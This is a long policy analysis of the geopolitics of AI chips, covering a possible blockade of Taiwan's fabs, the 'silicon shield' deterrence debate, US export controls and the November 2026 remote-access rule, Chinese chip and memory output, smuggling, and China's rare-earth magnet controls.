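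Ships and escorts are essential in a long blockade. CSIS particularly emphasises LNG carriers, which are specialised and hard to replace. Governments would also need to insure them and find crews willing to sail. Kavanagh opposes military intervention but supports investment in merchant ships, insurance and sailors, because attacks on shipping have become easier elsewhere too.

Relatively few ships could make a large difference to chip production. On 2024 figures, one gas cargo generates about 0.57 TWh of electricity, enough to run all of TSMC's operations in Taiwan for eight days. Four cargoes a month would meet TSMC's needs if the government gave it all that power, although its suppliers would need more. A shipload of coal provides only about a third as much electricity, so China would have a strong reason to attack the gas carriers and terminals first.

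The fabs' other needs are cheaper to secure. The head of Taiwan's semiconductor industry association has proposed a national helium reserve, modelled on the oil reserve. Chipmakers could also hold more spare parts and chemicals, although photoresist would need regular replacement. These stocks would let the fabs restart sooner after a blockade, perhaps by several weeks, even if they couldn't keep the fabs running during one.

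## Whether dependence on Taiwan's chips prevents war or invites it

The belief that Taiwan's chip factories protect it from attack, known as the silicon shield, combines two claims. One is that China holds back because it needs Taiwanese chips. The other is that the United States would fight for Taiwan because it needs them too. Either could be true without the other, and a policy that strengthens one may weaken the other.

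A simple inequality relates the two claims. China has reason to hold back as long as

C + p × W > V + G,

where C is what an attack would cost China even if the United States stayed out, p is the chance that the United States fights, and W is the extra cost of fighting it. V is the value to Beijing of gaining control of Taiwan, and G is what China would gain by halting its American rivals' chip supply. These are all Beijing's own estimates, and no government decides on war by arithmetic. The first claim is that chips make C large, and the second is that they raise p. Critics reply that chips also raise G.

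### Does China hold back because it needs the chips?

The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) sets out the claim that dependence on Taiwan's chips prevents war. Chinese companies could make only about 6 percent of the chips China's electronics industry needed, and the paper estimated that TSMC supplied 70 percent of the shortfall. China imported $350 billion of chips in 2020, twice what it spent on foreign oil. But TSMC's worldwide revenue that year was about $45 billion. Even with chip designers' markup included, TSMC can't have supplied close to 70 percent of those imports by value.

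The long peace in the Taiwan Strait is weak evidence that Taiwan's chips deter an invasion. The Communist government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, but TSMC was founded in 1987. For nearly four decades before that, something other than advanced chips kept China from invading, most likely the American navy and the difficulty of landing an army on the island.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), Sherry Hsiao argues that AI has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Xi regards unification as part of China's national "rejuvenation" and has tied his legacy to it, so he would want Taiwan even if it had no chip factories. Chinese regulators are also considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Hsiao points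 out that this would be an odd policy if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories.

Her argument works well against the idea that China would invade to capture the fabs. It doesn't show that chips fail to deter an invasion, because a government can want something for political reasons and still decide that the losses would be too great. The proposal would reduce those losses, though, since companies that no longer used TSMC would be hurt less if it stopped production. The proposal is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, because a government would want such a rule whether it was preparing for war or only expected Washington to cut its companies off.

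*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls may have weakened the shield in the same way. Washington has blocked Chinese companies from buying many of the best accelerators made in Taiwan, so they would lose much less than their American rivals if production stopped. In the inequality, the controls lower C and raise G.

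The fall in C is probably modest. The controls mainly concern AI chips, and Chinese factories still put other Taiwanese chips into phones, cars and computers. Washington also restricts sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, so Chinese fabs would need longer to replace those chips. Bloomberg's estimate that a blockade would cut Chinese output by 8.9 percent covers far more than the loss of chips. If economic losses restrain Beijing, its ordinary trade probably matters more than its supply of chips.

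### Would the United States fight for the chips?

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argues in a November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised by Voice of America (2026), that the United States must have an advantage in every layer of AI to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to do so. He takes the layers from Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, who describes AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin also answers Trump's charge that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, saying that Taiwanese investment in manufacturing has lowered America's technology costs.

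Lin does not spell out the military implications. A firm working for Taiwan's office in Washington had offered the magazine an earlier draft, *The future of AI* (Lin, 2026), which never mentions a Chinese attack. An opinion article in The Wall Street Journal (2026) was more direct, calling Taiwan "the factory floor for U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and arguing that Washington could not let its chief rival control it.

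Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities fears that this reasoning will lead to war. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026), he welcomes TSMC's new factories in Arizona but warns that the investment may come to look like a large bribe for American protection. He thinks guarding the company's plants in Taiwan can't justify fighting a nuclear-armed China.

The Arizona fabs are supposed to make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but for now they rely on Taiwan for packaging and research and would be worth much less without it. The danger he describes should therefore be greatest in the next few years, before Arizona can do more of this work itself.

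Lin and Goldstein both expect American dependence to make Washington more willing to defend Taiwan, but events in 2026 give this limited support. After meeting Xi in May, Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026). American AI companies were relying heavily on Taiwanese factories at the time. His administration had approved a separate $11 billion package the previous December, so he hadn't abandoned Taiwan, but he was willing to bargain over its defence.

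The American commitment to Taiwan, like China's claim to it, is older than the chip industry's present importance. In 1996, when Intel was well ahead of TSMC in chipmaking, President Clinton sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the area after China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan. According to *MOFA responds to US National Security Strategy* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the current administration's December 2025 strategy cites both Taiwan's chip manufacturing and its location, and gives priority to keeping enough military strength to deter a conflict.

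An invasion could ruin Taiwan's fabs even if the United States fought and won. The need for chips is therefore a strong reason for the United States to deter an invasion but a much weaker reason to fight once one has begun, and Beijing can work this out too. The reason to intervene is stronger in a blockade, because convoys could resupply fabs that were still intact.

### The incentive to halt a rival's supply

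A close AI race could give China a new reason to attack Taiwan. In Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's version of this argument, leaders in both countries come to believe that advanced AI will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The American lead depends on accelerators made in Taiwan that China can neither buy freely nor match at home. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead, they could slow it by stopping production in Taiwan. China would lose some chips too, but the United States would lose more.

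This opportunity would shrink as more production moved abroad, so China might prefer to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become much less dependent on Taiwan's chips before 2030. They add that Xi has told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, and that Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI developers would suffer far more than Chinese ones, and that China could go from being behind in chips to having a decisive lead. It reports that many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance of an invasion within a decade. It recommends that governments subsidise advanced fabs at home, and notes that China already spends the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act on its chip industry every year.

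How much China would gain depends partly on the accelerators that American companies already have. Suppose these companies start with L times as much computing power as Chinese ones and can add nothing, while Chinese capacity doubles every d months. China then catches up after

d × log₂ L months.

| American lead at the start | Chinese capacity doubles every 7 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
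| 3 times | 11 months | 22 months |
| 5 times | 16 months | 33 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 47 months |

The seven-month column assumes, in China's favor, that Chinese capacity would grow during a war as quickly as the world's does in peacetime. Even then, a tenfold American lead would be about threefold after a year without new chips, which is roughly the interruption that a 20-week blockade could cause. A blockade would help China most if the gap was already small, but a small gap also gives Chinese leaders less reason to feel desperate. Hsiao reports that Chinese models appear to have moved closer to the American frontier since May 2026. A small gap is most worrying if Beijing expects it to widen quickly.

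A blockade would also act slowly. Installed accelerators would keep working, so it would do almost nothing to stop an American company weeks away from a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to use faster methods, sabotaging any AI project that threatens to give one country dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres, though they think such strikes are probably unnecessary. If they are right, China could slow a particular American project in ways much less dangerous than attacking Taiwan. Stopping TSMC would affect every American project at once, but it would risk a war between nuclear powers.

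China has other reasons for caution. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention its weak economy, corruption scandals in its armed forces and their lack of combat experience. Chinese leaders may also think Americans are exaggerating how soon AI will match human abilities. China has put much of its effort into using AI in products such as robots, which doesn't require being first to build the most powerful model.

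The deadline is less sharp than it may look because, by the earlier estimate, TSMC will still make more than four-fifths of its most advanced wafers in Taiwan at the end of 2030. China could wait several years and still do great damage to American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter most in Beijing's decision. The AI race seems unlikely to cause a war by itself, but it could influence the timing if Chinese leaders were already considering one.

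### The relocation dilemma

Moving chip production to the United States would reduce what China could gain by attacking Taiwan, which lowers G in the inequality and makes an attack less attractive. But it might also make Americans less willing to defend the island, which would lower p and make an attack more attractive.

The second effect could easily be larger, because war with the United States would be so damaging. If W is ten times G, a drop of 10 percentage points in the chance of American intervention would cancel the benefit of relocation, even if relocation removed the whole AI incentive. If W is twenty times G, a drop of 5 points would cancel it. These ratios are only illustrative, but they show why Taiwan's government worries about small changes in American attitudes.

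Moving some fabs to Arizona should make little difference to whether the United States would defend Taiwan if its main reasons for fighting are the island's location and the confidence of allies such as Japan. Relocation could matter a great deal if the main reason is chips, although a commitment that depended on one industry was never very secure.

Exaggerated claims about chip production in Arizona are also dangerous for both the United States and Taiwan. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former National Security Council official, rejected rumours in a speech that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months. He expects it to rely heavily on Taiwanese manufacturing for many years. If American officials believed the rumours, they might become less committed to Taiwan while the United States was still almost as exposed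 to the loss of its chips as before.

Feith wants the United States to relocate production faster and to include packaging, circuit boards and older kinds of chip. He also wants Taiwan to spend more on drones and other weapons suited to a smaller defender. The second recommendation partly resolves the dilemma, because a better-armed Taiwan would be harder to invade whatever Washington decided.

Some Taiwanese fear that moving production abroad will hollow out their chip industry. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, dismissed this fear at the same event, saying the industry was doing better than ever. TSMC's building plans support his view, at least for this decade, and Taiwan's rule on keeping the newest processes at home gives the industry some further protection. But refusing to build in the United States would anger the government whose help Taiwan most needs, and Trump already accuses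 Taiwan of stealing an American industry.

### Disabling the fabs in an invasion

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed making Taiwan less valuable to an invader. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism. The United States and its allies would help evacuate the engineers. China would know that it could not capture a working chip industry and that its own companies would suffer from the loss.

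Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands intact. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, responded to similar American talk by saying that his armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities. Taiwanese people have good reason to object, because destroying the fabs would eliminate their most important industry, possibly in a war they were about to win, and could convince them that Americans cared more about the factories than about the island.

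Demolishing TSMC's fabs is probably also unnecessary. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, argued in 2022 that TSMC could not keep producing advanced chips without foreign equipment and components. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. A remote shutdown would be far better than explosives because engineers might be able to restart the machines if Taiwan survived.

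Both methods address the wrong danger if Hsiao is right that Beijing doesn't want Taiwan for its fabs. In the race argument, China gains by depriving American companies of chips, and disabling the fabs would do that as surely as a blockade. A threat to destroy the fabs lowers V slightly if China hopes to capture them, but it doesn't reduce G.

### Taiwan and AI at the Trump–Xi meetings

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December and discussed Taiwan and AI mostly as separate subjects. In Beijing in May, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in US–China relations and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The two leaders also agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

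When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides launched the AI dialogue but left Taiwan unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Xi wanted Trump to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwanese independence. For decades Washington has said only that it does not support independence. The White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the visit, but China's foreign ministry included it in its account, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

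Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. By this account, Trump kept the old wording. Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship.

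Changing the US position on Taiwanese independence from "does not support" to "opposes" would require no money or weapons, but Beijing might conclude that the United States had become less likely to fight. Bargaining over arms sales carries the same risk and would also leave Taiwan with fewer weapons. It would be safer for Washington to keep arming Taiwan while assuring Beijing that it won't back a formal declaration of independence. This could make waiting more acceptable to China without making an attack look easier.

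The AI talks could reduce the incentive to race if they eased each side's fear of a sudden breakthrough by the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems, to check whether a data centre is developing a dangerous new model without revealing its secrets. The current talks are far from this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists basic questions the two governments still need to address, including who should take part and how the talks relate to chip export controls. At an earlier meeting in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

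Hsiao recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, both at home and in Beijing. The argument should work better at home, where companies have obvious reasons to want peace in the Taiwan Strait. An American official who tells Beijing how badly a conflict would hurt the American AI industry also shows what China could gain from one.

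## American controls on chips and chipmaking tools sold to China

While American companies need Taiwanese factories to make their accelerators, Chinese companies need American technology to make almost any advanced chip. Since October 2022 the US government has used China's dependence to limit how much AI computing power the country can buy, build or rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, administers the rules.

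### How the controls work

BIS decides which accelerators need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The limit for a data-centre chip is 4,800. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. BIS also applies a second test, which factors in the chip's area, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips for use together.

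The United States has required a licence to export high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. Without enough of this memory, an accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data, so a shortage can hold back a company that has plenty of processors.

The limits on chipmaking tools work more slowly than the limits on chips, but they affect every chip a fab might make later. They cover many of the machines that deposit, etch and measure the finest layers. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has never received an extreme-ultraviolet machine from ASML, because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019 under American pressure.

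American rules also apply to many goods made abroad. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea use American machines, and their customers design chips with American software. If such a fab makes an accelerator that exceeds the limits and is meant for a Chinese customer, the foreign direct product rule requires an American licence, even if the chip never enters the United States. A foreign company that ignored the rule could lose its supply of American tools and parts. Washington therefore has the kind of legal authority over a hub that Farrell and Newman thought a government needed.

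The rule fails if a foundry doesn't know who its real customer is. Until 2024, TSMC made processors for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and those processors ended up with Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's best-known accelerators and had been on an American blacklist since 2019. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processors this way. BIS now makes foundries presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

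### Four years of changing rules

The rules of October 2022 covered accelerators, chip-design software and chipmaking tools. According to CSIS's *Export Control*, some license applications faced a presumption of denial, so officials would normally refuse them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just below the limits, and an update in October 2023 barred those too. By then Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own limits on tools. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, thought this left Washington better placed than when it acted alone, but noted that the rules had not resolved the problem of access to chips through cloud computing.

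The memory controls came in December 2024, in a package that also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive controlled goods. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the package offered countries such as Japan and the Netherlands exemptions if they adopted matching rules. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

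President Trump's policy on sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the 2023 limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After a meeting with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would permit sales of the much stronger H200. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export the H200 individually. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

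Beijing then became the main obstacle to H200 sales. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China began to let in some of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

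By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for about 90,000 at $27,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales or the estimate is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China.

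### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't import an accelerator can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. This was legal for years. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

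The new rule, in force since 19 November, leaves much of that position in place but restricts where the chips may go. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced accelerators needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. About 760 H200s exceed this limit, so the rule applies even to quite small clusters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that an operator can't split the computing among several linked sites to stay below the limit. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese.

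Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could become a loophole, since the same accelerators can train other models. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

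These were the main rules in early December 2026:

| Item or service | Rule |
|---|---|
| Blackwell accelerators and better | licence needed for China, normally refused |
| H200 | case-by-case review and a 25% tariff; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| High-bandwidth memory | licence needed for China |
| Advanced chipmaking tools | licence needed for China; Dutch and Japanese rules also apply |
| Chips from foreign fabs that use American technology | licence needed above the performance limits |
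| Remote use by Chinese companies | licence needed for chips in data centres that provide them more than 12 million TPP |
| Accelerators sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | licence needed, except for qualifying American-owned buyers |

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to reverse. Senate Banking chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters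 to track chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on foreign chipmaking tools and require ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

### What Chinese factories can produce

SMIC makes accelerators with older lithography machines that use 193 nm light. To print the finest layers, it exposes the wafer several times, and each exposure must line up precisely with the previous ones. This is slower and causes more defects than using an extreme-ultraviolet machine. SMIC has nevertheless moved from 7 nm-class phone processors in 2023 to 5 nm-class ones in late 2025, about five years after TSMC.

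The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's Ascend processors worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier. For a chip of about 6.7 square centimetres, the simple yield formula used above for the B300 gives a fall in defects from about 0.24 to 0.14 per square centimetre, though companies may count partly working chips differently.

Memory could now limit China's production of AI chips more than processors do. Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processors and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that before the December 2024 controls, Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, largely from Samsung, which was enough for 1.6 million accelerators. The controls therefore had little immediate effect. But SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough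 for 250,000 accelerators.

BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly a third of the computing power of a B300, so even 600,000 of them would equal only about 200,000 B300s, fewer than the 286,000 that a single 1 GW data centre can run.

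In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the accelerators Huawei made that year had 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and expanding production faster. His figures leave out other Chinese chip designers, and SMIC may have done better in 2026 than he expected. James wrote in August that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market, but that is weak evidence of how many there are, because the American and Chinese governments both restrict the main foreign competitor.

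### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. In a typical scheme, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers for its own data centre and then sends them to China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. If the central estimate is right, smuggling supplied nearly as many chips in 2024 as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and many of the smuggled chips were better than Huawei's.

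US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia now plans to require its foreign cloud customers to use software that can track processors for American government audits.

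Renting chips is safer for a Chinese company than smuggling them because there is no hardware to hide. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 accelerators through third parties after the first controls. More recently, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access a path of least resistance for companies trying to get round the controls. The November rule could therefore reduce China's access to computing power more than another limit on shipments would, provided that data-centre owners check who their customers are. These checks matter because a Chinese company can use a foreign shell company to rent chips as well as to buy them.

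### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Hsiao observes that Chinese models have moved closer since May 2026, which suggests that the gap is now towards the lower end of that range.

This is much less than the difference in chip production would suggest. If Chinese developers had 5 percent of the computing power of their American rivals, and capacity doubled every seven months, they would be about 30 months behind. They have more than 5 percent because they also use imported, smuggled or rented chips. They can also learn from published research and train their models on answers from American models, which is much cheaper than discovering everything themselves. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3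 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023.

The controls may affect a company's capacity to run experiments and serve customers more than its place in model rankings. A company short of chips can still put most of them into one excellent model, but that leaves fewer for other uses. The shortage could matter more as AI agents do a growing share of AI research, since each agent also needs computing power.

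### Can cheap electricity make up for worse chips?

Chinese accelerators use more electricity than American ones for the same work. In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's 384-chip system needed 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. If a Chinese data centre needed 2.5 times as much energy to match the output of an American one drawing 1 GW all year, it would use 21.9 TWh, compared with 8.8 TWh at the American site.

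The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that subsidies could cut the electricity price for Chinese data centres that use domestic chips to about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents.

| Yearly electricity cost | At 9.1 cents (US) | At 5.6 cents (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, 1 GW | $0.80 billion | $0.49 billion |
| Chinese chips, 2.5 GW | $1.99 billion | $1.23 billion |

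Cheaper power removes almost two-thirds of the Chinese site's disadvantage. The site would still pay about $430 million more a year than the American one, and its power price would have to fall to 3.6 cents to close the gap. But $430 million is only about 5 percent of the $8–10 billion that the owner of a 1 GW AI data centre writes off each year on buildings and equipment. China could also easily supply the additional 1.5 GW.

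A chip shortfall is much harder to make up. To match 286,000 B300s, the Chinese site would need more than 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is more than Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

### Do the controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls think that computing power is America's main advantage over China in AI, and that it makes no sense to sell it to China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China exploits. Even if China eventually makes all its own chips, delaying it by a year or two could be valuable if AI improves as quickly as many of its developers expect.

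Critics reply that every ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia, along with the revenue and experience they need to improve. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had a financial interest in this argument, but Chinese developers who build their software around Huawei's chips may be slow to return to Nvidia's. The controls also cost allies money, since ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

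Another drawback of the controls is the risk of retaliation. Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. It has already shown with rare earths that it can retaliate.

The H200 episode counts against the idea that American sales would keep China dependent. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip better than anything Huawei made, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry, although Chinese companies badly needed computing power. Critics of the controls can answer that Beijing had learned from four years of American bans not to rely on Nvidia. Even so, the chance to keep China as a loyal customer, if it ever existed, seems to have passed.

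The case for restricting tools and memory is stronger than for restricting accelerators alone, because a ban on accelerators gives Huawei more customers, while limits on tools and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Selling China accelerators but not the tools and memory needed to make them would in theory keep it most dependent, which is probably why Beijing has been reluctant to accept such sales.

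The dispute is over whether Chinese output is rising faster than it would have without the controls. Both sides expect output to rise, so an increase alone doesn't settle it. Washington left most of the tools for making older kinds of chip unrestricted, and China still built many new fabs for them with heavy state support, so it would probably have pursued self-sufficiency in advanced chips even without the controls.

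Memory will soon provide a better test of the controls. To make 600,000 accelerators a year, Huawei needs 4.8 million memory stacks. If CXMT makes 2 million, Huawei has to take the other 2.8 million from its stockpile or smuggle them in. If Huawei's output stalls when the stockpile runs out, the controls will have given the United States more time. If CXMT fills the gap with good memory made largely on Chinese machines, and China's share of the world's new computing power rises despite McGuire's forecast that it would fall, the critics will have the better case.

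## Chinese controls on rare earths and magnets

China's near-monopoly on rare-earth magnets is its strongest means of retaliating against American chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for many of these magnets, and within about two months some factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had stopped production because they could not get them.

### From ore to magnet

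Most of these magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is not especially scarce, but it always occurs mixed with other rare earths that are chemically almost identical. A mine crushes the ore and removes most of the waste rock, leaving a concentrate. A separation plant then dissolves the concentrate in acid and passes it through hundreds of tanks, where a solvent takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. Each tank improves the purity a little, and the plant ends up with separate oxide powders.

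Another plant turns the oxide into metal, usually by running an electric current through molten salt. The magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, grinds the alloy to a fine powder and presses it in a magnetic field so the grains line up. It then heats the block to about 1,000°C until the grains fuse, a process called sintering.

| Step | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | about 60% |
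| Mining, heavy rare earths | 83%, together with Myanmar |
| Separation and refining | 91% |
| Making metal | about 90% (2020) |
| Making alloy and sintered magnets | 94% (magnets only) |

S&P Global (2026) takes the shares for all mining and for refining from the IEA. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy is the source of the shares for heavy rare earths and magnets, and the US Department of Energy is the source of the figure for metal.

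### Why heavy rare earths are the chokepoint

Ordinary neodymium magnets weaken in the heat of a hard-working motor. Magnet makers prevent this by adding a few percent of dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare earths. Mountain Pass in California, the only active American rare-earth mine, contains very little of either. The main sources are clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar, and Myanmar's ore goes to Chinese plants.

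A new mine outside China isn't enough, because its concentrate must still be separated into individual rare earths. Serra Verde's Pela Ema mine in Brazil is rich in yttrium, a heavy rare earth, and the Center on Global Energy Policy considers it the most credible near-term source outside China. But the mine produces a mixed concentrate, and its owner has not yet decided whether to build a separation plant. Mountain Pass had the same problem for years and sold most of its concentrate to China until 2025. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia that year, but only in small amounts.

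Separation is also an unattractive business outside China. A plant has to process the cheap elements in its ore along with the valuable ones. In 2025 the oxide that magnet makers want most, a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium, sold for an average of $69 a kilogram. Lanthanum oxide, which oil refineries use, sold for $1, which doesn't cover the cost of separating it.

Dysprosium prices show how hard it is to avoid Chinese supply. In April 2026, S&P Global put dysprosium oxide delivered to North America at $2,000 a kilogram, ten times the Chinese price. The *China Rare Earth Export Review* (2026), from the metals-data firm SMM, found a premium of only 30–40 percent over Chinese domestic prices for heavy rare earths. The two figures probably describe different buyers, with the smaller premium paid by those who have a Chinese licence and the larger by those who need material from elsewhere.

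Most manufacturers could bear even the higher price. An electric-car motor with 1.5 kilograms of magnets that are 4 percent dysprosium needs about 70 grams of the oxide, which costs $14 at the Chinese price and $140 at the North American one. A shortage is the greater danger, because a factory that can't get the 70 grams has to stop making a car worth $40,000.

### Where the materials enter AI supply

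Robots and drones are the most exposed AI products because their motors have to be both light and powerful. Most published estimates put the magnets in a humanoid robot at 2 to 4 kilograms. At 3 kilograms each, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes of magnets, nearly half of what the United States imports directly from China in a year. Designers can use weaker magnets that contain no rare earths, but this makes the motors heavier, so the robot needs more power to move its own limbs.

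Data centres need magnets too. Disk drives, which still hold much of the data that AI companies train on, use them to move the arm that reads the disk. Many of the fans and pumps that cool the computers also have magnet motors, but a fan in a building can use a heavier motor without magnets. A shortage would therefore delay new disk drives more than new cooling systems. Existing equipment would keep working, since a magnet normally lasts longer than the machine around it.

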